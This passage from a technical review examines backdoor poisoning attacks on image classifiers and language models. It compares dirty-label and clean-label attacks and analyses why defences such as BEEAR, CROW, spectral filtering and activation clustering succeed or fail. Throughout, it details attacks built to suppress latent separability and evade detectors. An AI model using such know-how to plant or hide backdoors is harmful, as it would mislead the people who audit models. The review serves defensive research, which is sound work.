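DeCE's results do not match either. Its designers reported an ASR of zero on coding tasks, where the attacker chooses the output paired with the trigger, as in a dirty-label attack. In the cross-test, however, its average ASR against dirty-label attacks was between 52% and 60%. The gap could come from the change of task, since DeCE was designed for code and most of the cross-test concerns classification, or from settings that did not suit the new models. Either way, DeCE's middling scores are weak evidence that its assumption partly holds for both kinds of backdoor.

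Zeng and colleagues' explanation of these results also does not fit RepGuard and DeCE very well. They argue that dirty-label backdoors sit in isolated features, which BEEAR and CROW are suited to removing. Clean-label backdoors, they say, are entangled with normal processing, so RepGuard and DeCE suit them better because these defences reshape the model's representations. But RepGuard works by separating abnormal features from useful ones, which should be easiest when the abnormal features are isolated. And DeCE did slightly better on the dirty-label version of the backdoor in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. Zeng and colleagues may still be right about the features themselves.

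### What designers usually test

If most designers test their defences only on dirty-label attacks, the methodological explanation would predict failure on clean-label ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 defences from papers published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all of them at nine leading security and AI conferences. They found that the "vast majority" of the designers had tested their methods only on dirty-label attacks, and that almost none had considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet.

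These habits affect which methods get published. A researcher who tries several ideas on dirty-label backdoors will publish the one that works there, and it may depend on details that clean-label backdoors lack. Its failures on clean-label backdoors would then look systematic even if a modest change could fix them. This could explain the results for BEEAR and CROW, which were developed using only attacks that pair the trigger with the attacker's output. It does not explain why RepGuard would fail on dirty-label attacks, which is another reason to try to replicate that result.

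The word "unified" in a paper's description can hide the same gap. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, describe a unified framework for language models, but what it unifies is the detection of triggered inputs and the removal of the backdoor. For detection, DUP measures how far an input's activations lie from the average for clean inputs. If $h$ is an input's activation vector at one layer, and $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance for clean inputs at that layer, the distance $d$ is given by

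$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

DUP measures an input's distance from clean inputs, giving more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs rarely vary, and averages this distance over the three layers that best separate the normal classes. It adds a second score, which is high when the changes from layer to layer are mostly in a single direction, and flags inputs whose combined score is above a threshold. To remove the backdoor, it trains a copy of the model to give different outputs from the original on the flagged inputs while still classifying clean inputs correctly.

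Hu and colleagues tested DUP on four triggers: a rare word, the fixed sentence about a 3D film, a sentence structure and a biblical style. They poisoned 20% of the training data each time. On SST-2, the ASR fell from 82–100% to 0–5.8% across four models, although one model's clean accuracy dropped by 12 points. All four attacks began as dirty-label attacks, and the experiments don't compare them with clean-label versions. DUP's detector might well work on clean-label versions too, since it uses only triggered inputs and not training labels, but this is an untested guess.

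### UltraClean: one filter for both, in images

For image classifiers, there is an older method that its designers did test on both paradigms. Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, assume that a trigger is a kind of noise, whether or not a person can see it, and that its effect grows as the image passes through the network. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, backdoor included. For each training image, UltraClean makes two copies with standard noise-removal filters and runs all three versions through the model. If $v$ is the list of class probabilities for the original, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the lists for the copies, the image's score is

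$$s = \lVert v - v_1\rVert_1 + \lVert v - v_2\rVert_1$$

Each term sums the absolute changes in the probabilities. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, often as much as 30% of the data, and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose a dirty-label attack adds a trigger to a picture of an aeroplane and labels it "dog". The backdoored model predicts "dog", but once a filter weakens the trigger, the prediction should move back towards "aeroplane". This gives the picture a high score, so UltraClean would catch it. In a clean-label attack, the picture under the trigger is a dog, so the prediction may not change. UltraClean should therefore work against clean-label attacks only to the extent that the model relies on the trigger, as it does when the picture is hard to classify.

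The results broadly fit this reasoning. On four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from at least 97% to at most 3.1%, and accuracy fell by no more than about two points. On Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which uses images altered to make them hard to classify, removing 30% of the whole dataset removed 97% of the poisoned images and cut the ASR from 100% to 1.6%. On Barni and colleagues' clean-label attack, which leaves image content easy to classify, removing the same share of the dataset removed only 40% of the poisoned images, compared with the 30% expected from random removal. The ASR still fell from 51.5% to 1.9%, but accuracy also dropped, from 95.5% to 88.5%. The two attacks used different datasets, which may account for some of the difference in results.

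Zhao and Lao also ran an easier version of the test, in which the defender knows which class contains the poison. For Barni and colleagues' attack, the remaining ASR ranged from 0% to 62% across ten target classes of road signs, and for one class it fell only from 67.6% to 61.9%. Another clean-label attack, which hides the trigger in the training images, was much easier to stop. Its ASR ended below 5% in nine of ten ImageNet classes and at 27.5% in the tenth.

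UltraClean therefore works against both dirty-label and clean-label attacks, though not against every clean-label attack. Like Khaddaj and colleagues' filter based on trigger strength, it protects image classifiers by filtering the training data. A defender who downloads a finished language model never sees that data. The two methods weaken the general claim that no single assumption can work against both kinds of attack, but they do not contradict the cross-test.

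### From a failed defence to its cause

A failed defence shows at most which assumption to examine. For example, BEEAR leaves the ASR of clean-label backdoors near 90%, which could have any of three explanations. The triggers may not shift activations in the one consistent direction that BEEAR requires. The shift may be consistent but lie in another layer or on earlier tokens, since Zeng, Sun and colleagues search only in the ninth layer and on the last five tokens. Or the search may find the right direction, but the fine-tuning may be too weak to counter it. Only the first two explanations would mean that the model encodes clean-label backdoors differently from dirty-label ones.

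BEEAR and CROW rest on different assumptions but share a procedure, so their failing together is weaker evidence than two independent failures would be. Both work on a finished model, use gradients to find a harmful perturbation to its internal vectors, and train the model to resist it. Clean-label backdoors might defeat this procedure even if both assumptions hold.

Researchers could settle part of this by measuring the assumptions directly. Min and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models on clean and triggered inputs, and the same comparison would work for clean-label backdoors. If the abrupt changes between layers were missing, CROW's assumption would have failed, and if they were present, the problem would be in the fine-tuning or its settings.

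Even if a defence's assumption were confirmed to fail, the cause would still be unclear, because the amount of poison, the difficulty of the examples and the strength of the backdoor often vary along with the labels. The ASR after a defence cannot separate these influences because it measures only whether the backdoor still works.

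## How image classifiers learn and separate the two kinds of poison

Activations and gradients give more direct evidence of how a model stores a backdoor than the ASR does, and researchers have studied them longest in image classifiers. In 2018, two teams reported that a backdoored classifier separates poisoned from clean training images in its later layers, even when they have the same label. The assumption that this always happens became known as latent separability. If it held for dirty-label poison but not for clean-label poison, that would be direct evidence that models encode the two differently.

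### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the observation into a filter. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and collects, for one label at a time, the late-layer activation vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the images with that label. The defender then subtracts their mean $\bar{r}$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most, which is their top singular vector. Each image gets the score

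$$\tau_i = \left((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new model on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, so the defender needs a rough idea of how many there could be.

The direction $v$ should point towards the poison for a simple reason. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and that the average poisoned activation differs from the average clean one by a vector $\Delta$. The covariance of the whole class is then

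$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds variance only along $\Delta$. If the term is large enough, $v$ turns towards $\Delta$ and the poisoned images get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the filter works whenever $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter can also work with smaller gaps.

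Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with mislabelled images that carried a small mark, such as a single altered pixel. In their main runs with 500 poisoned images, at most seven survived the filter, and the retrained model's ASR was within about a point of a clean model's. With 250 poisoned images, the filter removed all of them for the four strongest backdoors, which had an ASR of about 98% or more, but missed between 7 and 57 for the four weaker ones. Weaker backdoors leave a weaker trace, and clean-label backdoors are usually weaker than dirty-label ones.

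The filter failed on the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues reason that a network amplifies the trigger from layer to layer because the trigger alone strongly predicts the label.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for the two groups more directly in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They took the activations of the last hidden layer, compressed them to a few dimensions and split each class in two with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This gives two clusters even when a class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison.

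Chen and colleagues offered three ways to decide. An unusually small cluster is suspect, because clean classes tend to split into halves of similar size. A second check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the other, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the defender averages it over all the points. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if the average exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The last check is to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and see how the new model classifies it. Mislabelled stop signs should come out as stop signs.

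In tests on handwritten digits, street signs and film reviews, all using dirty-label attacks, the clustering almost always put more than 99% of the poison in a different cluster from the clean examples.

### Why correct labels strain the assumption

Both teams attributed the separation to the wrong labels. According to Chen and colleagues, the network recognises a clean speed-limit sign by its speed-limit features, but classifies a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign from its stop-sign features plus the sticker. The gap $\Delta$ therefore has two parts, one from the image's content and one from the trigger. In a plain clean-label attack, the content comes from the target class, so the first part nearly vanishes. The second part may also shrink, because the network hardly needs the trigger to predict the label, and training therefore puts less pressure on it to amplify the trigger.

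The retraining check would also miss clean-label poison, even if k-means had isolated it perfectly. A new model would assign the poisoned images their given label, so the check would pass the cluster as legitimate.

An early test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* supports this. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) built a clean-label attack whose training images do not visibly contain the trigger, then ran the spectral filter on the class they knew was poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, of which up to 100 could have been poison. It found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best case. A random choice of 135 images would have caught about 15, so in most pairs the poisoned images lay closer to the middle of the class than ordinary ones did.

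Turner and colleagues' attack gives the opposite result. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, measured the silhouette score of six attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images for each. The five dirty-label attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and Turner and colleagues' scored 0.40, the third highest of the six. The spectral filter found 94% of the clean-label poison, compared with 54% to 98% for the dirty-label attacks. SPECTRE, a later filter based on robust statistics, found all of the clean-label poison.

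The difference between these two clean-label attacks makes sense in terms of $\Delta$. Turner and colleagues' altered images no longer look typical of their class, so the network has to rely on the trigger. Saha and colleagues' images look typical and don't contain the trigger. Both sets of images are correctly labeled, so the label alone does not determine whether poison separates.

Nor is separation inherent to backdoors, since Qi and colleagues also designed attacks that work well while suppressing most of it.

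### A fast task and a slow one

By 2024 researchers had many attacks and defences but no general account of which defences would fail against which attacks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tried to provide one in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They tested 12 defences against 14 attacks on image classifiers, though one defence, which looks for backdoors in a model's weights, was tested against only three of the attacks. Every defence in the main comparison failed against at least one attack.

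Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that models learn backdoors quickly. On CIFAR-10, three dirty-label attacks reached an ASR close to 100% within about ten epochs (passes through the data), long before the classifier was accurate on clean images. They therefore treat training a backdoored model as two tasks in sequence, first the backdoor and then normal classification. To check this simplification, they trained one model on poisoned data for 10 epochs and then on clean data alone for 100. The ASR was still 100% at the end.

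Their central theorem explains why the second task does not erase the first. Let $\theta_b$ be the model's weights after the backdoor stage and $\theta_c$ its weights after the clean stage. For a very wide network, whose behaviour changes almost linearly with its weights, the output on a triggered input $x_b$ is

$$f(x_b, \theta_c) = f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b)$$

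The last term is the effect of the clean stage on the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two vectors in it are perpendicular, a property they call orthogonality. The term is then zero, and

$$f(x_b, \theta_c) = f(x_b, \theta_b)$$

so the backdoor persists unchanged. They also proved a looser result for vectors that are not quite perpendicular. If $R_b$ and $R_c$ are the average squared errors on triggered inputs after the backdoor stage and after the clean stage, and $\delta(x_b)$ is the change that the clean stage makes to the output, then

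$$R_c \leq 2R_b + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(x_b)^2\right]$$

This follows from the inequality $(a+b)^2 \leq 2a^2 + 2b^2$. Under a further technical assumption, the last term is small when the gradients of the two tasks have little overlap.

The theorem assumes separate stages, a nearly linear network and orthogonality. The conclusion follows from these assumptions in one line, so the main question is whether trained networks satisfy them.

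To measure orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss gradient over a batch of 1,024 clean images and over a batch of 1,024 triggered ones, then computed the angle between the two averages. This angle is similar but not identical to the one in the theorem, which concerns the gradient of the model's output and the total movement of the weights. Following earlier work, they count about 70 degrees as orthogonal. This standard is generous, since the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34 and the cosine of a right angle is zero.

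The other property is linearity. They argue that a strong backdoor pushes some neurons to such high values that the network acts on triggered inputs almost like a single linear function, and that a flat boundary can then separate those inputs from clean ones. To measure linearity, they took the 3% of neurons that contribute most on poisoned inputs, added random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, and scored how well a linear regression predicted the changes in its outputs, with 1 being a perfect fit. An unpoisoned classifier had an angle of 42 degrees and a linearity of 0.47.

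### The clean-label attacks among the fourteen

Three of the 14 attacks keep correct labels: CL, by Turner and colleagues; SIG, by Barni and colleagues, which overlays a faint striped pattern; and Reflection, which adds what looks like a reflection in glass. All 14 backdoors had an ASR of at least 94% on CIFAR-10, so differences in strength distort this comparison less than most. The table gives the scores at the end of training and the results of two defences. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the model.

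| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Angle | Linearity | ASR after fine-pruning (%) | Poison found by activation clustering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | dirty | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 100 |
| TrojanNN | patch | dirty | 75.2° | 1.00 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Dynamic | patch | dirty | 73.8° | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Input-aware | patch | dirty | 70.7° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 100 |
| CL | patch | clean | not scored | not scored | 3.7 | 0 |
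| Blend | blended image | dirty | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.9 | 100 |
| SIG | blended image | clean | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1 | 100 |
| Reflection | blended image | clean | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Instagram | filter | dirty | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6 | 100 |
| DFST | filter | dirty | 64.5° | 0.79 | 0.1 | 100 |
| WaNet | invisible | dirty | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Invisible | invisible | dirty | 70.0° | 1.00 | 0.0 | 100 |
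| Lira | invisible | dirty | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4 | 98 |
| Composite | mixed natural features | dirty | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3 | 0 |

The average angle is 67 degrees for the two clean-label attacks with scores and 68 degrees for the eleven dirty-label ones. Linearity averages 0.83 for the clean-label attacks and 0.92 for the dirty-label ones, but several dirty-label attacks score just as low as the clean-label ones. Models also learned SIG and Reflection early, reaching attack success rates of 98% and 96% after ten epochs, when they classified only 75% of clean images correctly.

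Trigger form predicts angle and linearity better than labelling does. Excluding the composite attack, the only one of its type, the four trigger families account for about 55% of the variation in angle and 52% of the variation in linearity, while labelling accounts for 8% and 22%. Some of this is chance, since random groupings of the same sizes would account for about 27% on average with four groups and 9% with two. Only two clean-label attacks were scored, so labelling may still have a modest effect on linearity.

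No defence in the comparison worked on one kind of backdoor and failed on the other, which is the pattern that Zeng and colleagues report for language models. Fine-pruning removed CL, which uses a patch, as easily as it removed the dirty-label patches. Three detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger also caught CL, but all three missed SIG and Reflection, along with three dirty-label attacks. Activation clustering found none of the poison for four attacks, two of each kind.

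How well a defence works also depends on the dataset. Activation clustering found all of SIG's poison on CIFAR-10 but none on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. After a defence that prunes sensitive neurons, SIG's ASR was under 1% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on GTSRB.

### How far to trust the scores

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences are particularly weak against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The two attacks with the smallest angles, Reflection and Composite, resist nearly every defence on CIFAR-10. The scores predict little in the middle of the range. Fine-pruning should work best on highly orthogonal attacks, yet it left Lira and SIG, both at more than 72 degrees, with attack success rates of 60% and 79%, and nearly eliminated the two filter attacks, whose angles are under 65 degrees. SIG's low linearity should have protected it from statistical filters, but activation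 clustering, SPECTRE and one other statistical filter found all of its poison.

The angle also depends on things unrelated to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues changed the network's activation function from the usual ReLU to Softplus, a smooth alternative, the angle for BadNets fell from 79 to 47 degrees, while the ASR stayed at 100%. For the same attack, the angle was 60 degrees in a network with four convolutional layers and 76 in one with eight. The angle for WaNet was 60 degrees in one experiment and 74 in another, although the two set-ups appear to be the same. The 11-degree gap between SIG and Reflection is therefore too small to interpret.

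Some differences are larger than this noise. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the triggers but changed the training so that a trigger worked only on images from one chosen class. The model then had to use the content of the image as well as the trigger. The angles fell to between 47 and 53 degrees for all three triggers tested. For one pair of classes, fine-pruning left a patch backdoor with an ASR of 50%. In contrast, raising the share of poison from 1% to 50% changed the angles by less than four degrees.

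This experiment suggests that the main influence is how far the training data force the model to link the trigger to ordinary content, rather than the label or the shape of the trigger. Clean-label poison allows the model to form this link but doesn't require it, because every example with the trigger belongs to the target class. However, one experiment that changed only the labels, covered later, did find a change in the feature space.

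### Work since 2024

Recent theory has mostly assumed orthogonality without testing it. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) bases its results on an assumption of "generic trigger orthogonality". *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor along a direction that clean data does not use. It also notes that Zhang and colleagues gave no bound on an attack's success.

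In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the clean task first, then the backdoor, then a third task that removes the backdoor. They derive that the third task should undo the backdoor's change to the weights while staying perpendicular to the change made by the clean task. They justify the new order by orthogonality, but acknowledge that the clean and backdoor tasks overlap in some attacks. In those attacks, no update can completely undo the backdoor's change and also stay exactly perpendicular to the clean task's change.

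Zhu and colleagues also give a reason to distrust low ASRs after a defence. They took models that three defences had apparently repaired and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on data containing a handful of poisoned examples. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the same fine-tuning. Some of the defences that seemed to succeed in Zhang and colleagues' comparison may likewise have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

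More direct tests of separability have had mixed results. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied activation clustering to language models that process speech and found that the poison from one of its attacks formed no visible cluster. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that adding a modest amount of clean-label poison to a dirty-label attack made the backdoor much harder to detect. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) found that even attacks designed to avoid separation leave prominent backdoor neurons in the weights.

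*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) scores each training image with two models. A separate, weak model can reveal labels that do not match their images, while the suspect model tends to be unusually confident on images that contain the trigger. Either score can expose many ordinary dirty-label attacks. Clean-label poison, including SIG and Turner and colleagues' attack, overlaps heavily with clean images in the weak model's scores because its labels are correct, but it still tends to stand out in the suspect model's scores.

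## Attributing a backdoor's effect to internal features

Measurements of whole activation vectors and gradients can show that a model treats poisoned inputs differently, but not which features produce the attacker's label. To find those features in language models, Zeng and colleagues measured how much a backdoor changes the logit margin (the target label's score minus the original label's), then estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to that change.

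### Splitting the shift in the margin

A poisoned model given a triggered input differs from a clean model given an ordinary one in both weights and input. To separate the effects of the two, Zeng and colleagues ran both models on both kinds of input, giving four conditions.

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | CC | CT |
| Poisoned model | PC | PT |

The clean model should be fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Otherwise, changes from ordinary fine-tuning would look like effects of the poison.

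Let $g^{CC}$, $g^{CT}$, $g^{PC}$ and $g^{PT}$ be the margins in the four conditions. The whole effect of the backdoor is

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = g^{PT} - g^{CC}$$

The trigger effect is the change from adding the trigger to the clean model's input, and the weight effect is the change from swapping in the poisoned weights while the input stays clean:

$$\Delta_{\text{trigger}} = g^{CT} - g^{CC}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{weight}} = g^{PC} - g^{CC}$$

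If these two effects simply added up, their sum would equal the total. The interaction $I$ is whatever they leave over:

$$I = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{trigger}} - \Delta_{\text{weight}} = (g^{PT} - g^{PC}) - (g^{CT} - g^{CC})$$

The first bracket on the right is the trigger's effect in the poisoned model, and the second is its effect in the clean one. The interaction is therefore the amount that poisoning adds to the trigger's effect. The split holds for any four numbers, so it requires no assumptions about how the model works.

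For example, Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor with a phrase trigger in Gemma-2-9B, using the AG News topics. The total shift in the margin was +18.7. The phrase moved the clean model's margin by +0.5, and the poisoned weights moved the margin on ordinary news items by 0.0. The interaction is therefore 18.7 − 0.5 − 0.0 = 18.2, or 97% of the total. The phrase multiplies the odds of the target label over the original label by about 1.6 in the clean model and about 130 million in the poisoned one.

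The other two dirty-label attacks on the same model and dataset gave similar results.

| Trigger | Total | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +27.1 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 | 86.6% |
| Phrase | +18.7 | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 | 97.0% |
| Style | +15.4 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 | 89.1% |

For the rare word, the weight effect raises the margin by 2.9 on news items that contain no trigger, which multiplies the odds of the target label by about 18. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was still 93.0%, compared with 93.3% for a clean model, presumably because most margins were too far below zero for the shift to change the predicted label.

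### The missing clean-label figures

All three of these attacks are dirty-label. Zeng and colleagues publish no such split for a clean-label attack in the main text or the appendices. They report how features behave in each of the four conditions for all 54 of their backdoors, so they did run those conditions on clean-label models, and calculating the missing margins would have taken little extra work.

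Their absence weakens the argument. Zeng and colleagues use the large interaction to decide what the features need to explain, and then compare features across both paradigms, but they have not shown that the interaction is what needs explaining in clean-label backdoors. The split would also have been the simplest direct comparison of the two paradigms, because it does not depend on a sparse autoencoder.

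Matching the two kinds of backdoor on strength requires knowing their total shifts. The ASR can't be used instead, because the phrase and rare-word backdoors both reached 100% with different total shifts, 18.7 and 27.1 respectively. If clean-label shifts are smaller, that alone could move features across the thresholds that separate Zeng and colleagues' feature types.

The trigger effect is one of the missing numbers, but by definition it involves only the clean model, so it is the same for both paradigms if the trigger, labels and test inputs are the same. Only the weight effect and the interaction can then differ. Zeng and colleagues found that the poisoned weights alone raise more features in clean-label models than in dirty-label ones, which suggests that the weight effect is larger in clean-label models. Comparing the margins would have tested this.

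### Why a working backdoor has a large interaction

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor needs both a trigger and poisoned weights by definition. This makes a large interaction unsurprising. Its share of the total is

$$\frac{I}{\Delta_{\text{total}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{trigger}} + \Delta_{\text{weight}}}{\Delta_{\text{total}}}$$

An attacker picks a trigger that means little to a clean model, which keeps the trigger effect small. The attacker also wants the backdoored model to behave normally on ordinary inputs, which usually keeps the weight effect small. But a high attack success rate (ASR) requires a large total effect. A successful attack therefore tends to have a share close to 100%.

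The same reasoning applies to clean-label attacks. On Gemma and AG News, Zeng and colleagues' clean-label backdoors had attack success rates of 94.6% to 99.9%, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.1 points of the clean model's. Their interaction is probably large as well, so the dirty-label figures are not evidence of a difference between the two types of attack.

A backdoor can work without any interaction in the margin. If the margins were −10 for CC, −4 for CT, −4 for PC and +2 for PT, the model would give the attacker's label only under PT, as a backdoor should. Yet the trigger and the weights would each add 6, which accounts for the total rise of 12 and leaves an interaction of zero. In a two-label task, the same margins correspond to target probabilities of almost zero under CC, 1.8% under each of CT and PC, and 88% under PT, so the interaction accounts for about 96% of the rise in probability.

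Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study the joint effect of two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whether two exposures interact, and how strongly, depends on the chosen scale, and that an interaction need not have a meaningful causal interpretation. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* adds that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that their split does not assume that the mechanisms inside the model add up independently.

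For these three attacks, the measurements rule out the possibility that the trigger and the weights each supply part of a push that succeeds only when they combine. They do not show whether the model produces the interaction with a few dedicated features or with many ordinary ones.

### From the margin to single features

A language model turns its final residual vector into logits by multiplying it by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one column for each token. Subtracting the original label's column from the target label's gives the direction along which the margin grows:

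$$d_{\text{logit}} = W_U[:, y_t] - W_U[:, y_s]$$

Suppose for now that the autoencoder reads the final residual vector $r$, and ignore the rescaling (normalisation) that the model applies before the unembedding. Let $w_i$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ its activation, and $e = r - \hat{r}$ the part of $r$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The margin is then a sum:

$$g = d_{\text{logit}}^{\top} r = \sum_i z_i\,(w_i^{\top} d_{\text{logit}}) + d_{\text{logit}}^{\top}(b_{\text{pre}} + e)$$

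Zeng and colleagues take each feature's term in this sum as its contribution in condition $c$:

$$\text{Attr}_i^{c}(x) = z_i^{c}(x)\,(w_i^{\top} d_{\text{logit}})$$

A feature scores high if it is strongly active and its direction overlaps with the direction that favours the target label. This is a form of direct logit attribution, an established technique. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies it to attention heads with the same simplification about normalisation.

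To find the features behind a backdoor, Zeng and colleagues average the change in this score between CC and PT over inputs from the source class:

$$\Delta\text{Attr}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Attr}_i^{PT}(x) - \text{Attr}_i^{CC}(x)\right]$$

They rank the features by the absolute value of this change and keep the top ones. A feature can raise the margin by becoming inactive. For example, one feature in the Gemma model had an average activation of 15.6 under CC and zero under PT, and its contribution rose by 5.47. Its overlap with the target direction must therefore be about −0.35, which means it normally supports the original label.

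The ranking uses the total change, although Zeng and colleagues say they want the features behind the interaction. Because a feature's score is proportional to its activation, they could have split each score in the same way as the margin and ranked features by

$$\text{Attr}_i^{PT} - \text{Attr}_i^{PC} - \text{Attr}_i^{CT} + \text{Attr}_i^{CC}$$

This might change little for the three dirty-label attacks, since the interaction makes up most of the total. We can't tell how much it would change for clean-label attacks without the missing margins.

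The number of features is also ambiguous. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues describe taking the top 30 "per attribution side", and most of their counts cover 60 features per backdoor. They most likely took 30 features whose changes favour the target label and 30 whose changes oppose it. If so, half of the features they analyse change in ways that oppose the backdoor, by this measure, and they do not report the two halves separately.

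### Effects that the direct path misses

The sum above is exact only at the end of the network. Zeng and colleagues do not say which layer their autoencoders read. If it is an earlier one, a feature can also affect the answer by changing what later layers do. To a first approximation, its full contribution is

$$z_i\, w_i^{\top}\, \nabla_r g$$

where $\nabla_r g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual vector at the autoencoder's layer. This gradient takes account of every later layer, while Zeng and colleagues' formula replaces it with $d_{\text{logit}}$, as if the feature's direction passed to the output untouched. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which derives a similar score for attention heads, notes that the shortcut biases the results for heads in early layers.

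The shortcut also misses the indirect effects of features at earlier tokens. A language model predicts the label from the residual vector of the last token, so a feature that responds to a trigger word earlier in the input can affect the label only through attention heads in later layers. That feature could therefore be essential to the backdoor and still have a direct contribution of zero.

Later layers can also undo what earlier ones write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. They then estimated how a layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to the strongest directions in the previous layer's output. Where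 this correction was present, many responses clustered around −1, meaning the layer cancels the direction completely, while others clustered around +0.5, meaning it adds half as much again.

A direct-path score would overstate the effect of a feature that the next layer cancels and understate the effect of one that the next layer reinforces. Patrawala and colleagues did not study backdoors or measure individual autoencoder features, so the size of this error in Zeng and colleagues' results is unknown. A simple check would be to compare the sum of all the features' contributions with the measured shift in the margin, but Zeng and colleagues do not report this sum.

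### What the autoencoder leaves out

The attribution leaves out the reconstruction error $e$, which can also affect the margin. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may miss relevant directions or split them among several features, and they describe their results as an approximation. They also used existing public autoencoders that were not trained to represent these backdoors.

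Antoun and colleagues found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them can disable a backdoor completely. They did this to the residual stream in the middle of their 8-billion-parameter model, using autoencoders that had never seen the triggers in training. In two of these runs, the share of triggered prompts that switched language fell to 16% for French and 0% for German before the researchers removed any features. Even some autoencoders trained on text containing the trigger eliminated the French switch completely.

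Those autoencoders were extremely sparse, with a target of one to five active features per token. The Gemma and Llama autoencoders in Zeng and colleagues' tests of different settings have between about 60 and 256, so they should lose less information. But attribution depends on how much of the difference between PT and CC lies in the reconstruction error, which average reconstruction quality does not measure.

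### Features that reflect the answer

Even a feature with a direct path to the output may only reflect an answer the model has already computed. The formula favours such features, because the features that overlap most with the target label's direction often represent the label itself. In a news classifier with "sports" as the target, a sports feature would be inactive on an ordinary business story and active once the backdoor had changed the answer to "sports", so it would score high however the backdoor worked.

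Antoun and colleagues observed something similar in the final layer of their model, using a better, gradient-based measure of attribution. Three features that responded to the French trigger ranked in the top 20 by attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, respectively. The strongest of them mainly promoted common French words. Yet when they removed all three features, the share of French output rose from 71% to 77%, and adding any one of the features on prompts without the trigger produced French at most 3% of the time. But in a middle layer, removing a small set of features cut the share of French output from 82% to 3%.

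The direct-path formula might well have ranked those middle-layer features low, because the trigger's signal is still separate from ordinary language processing there and may overlap little with the model's scores for French words. This makes it hard to choose a layer. The formula works best near the output, where the direct path is nearly the whole path, but many features there only reflect the answer. Features in earlier layers are more likely to control the answer, but the formula measures their influence poorly.

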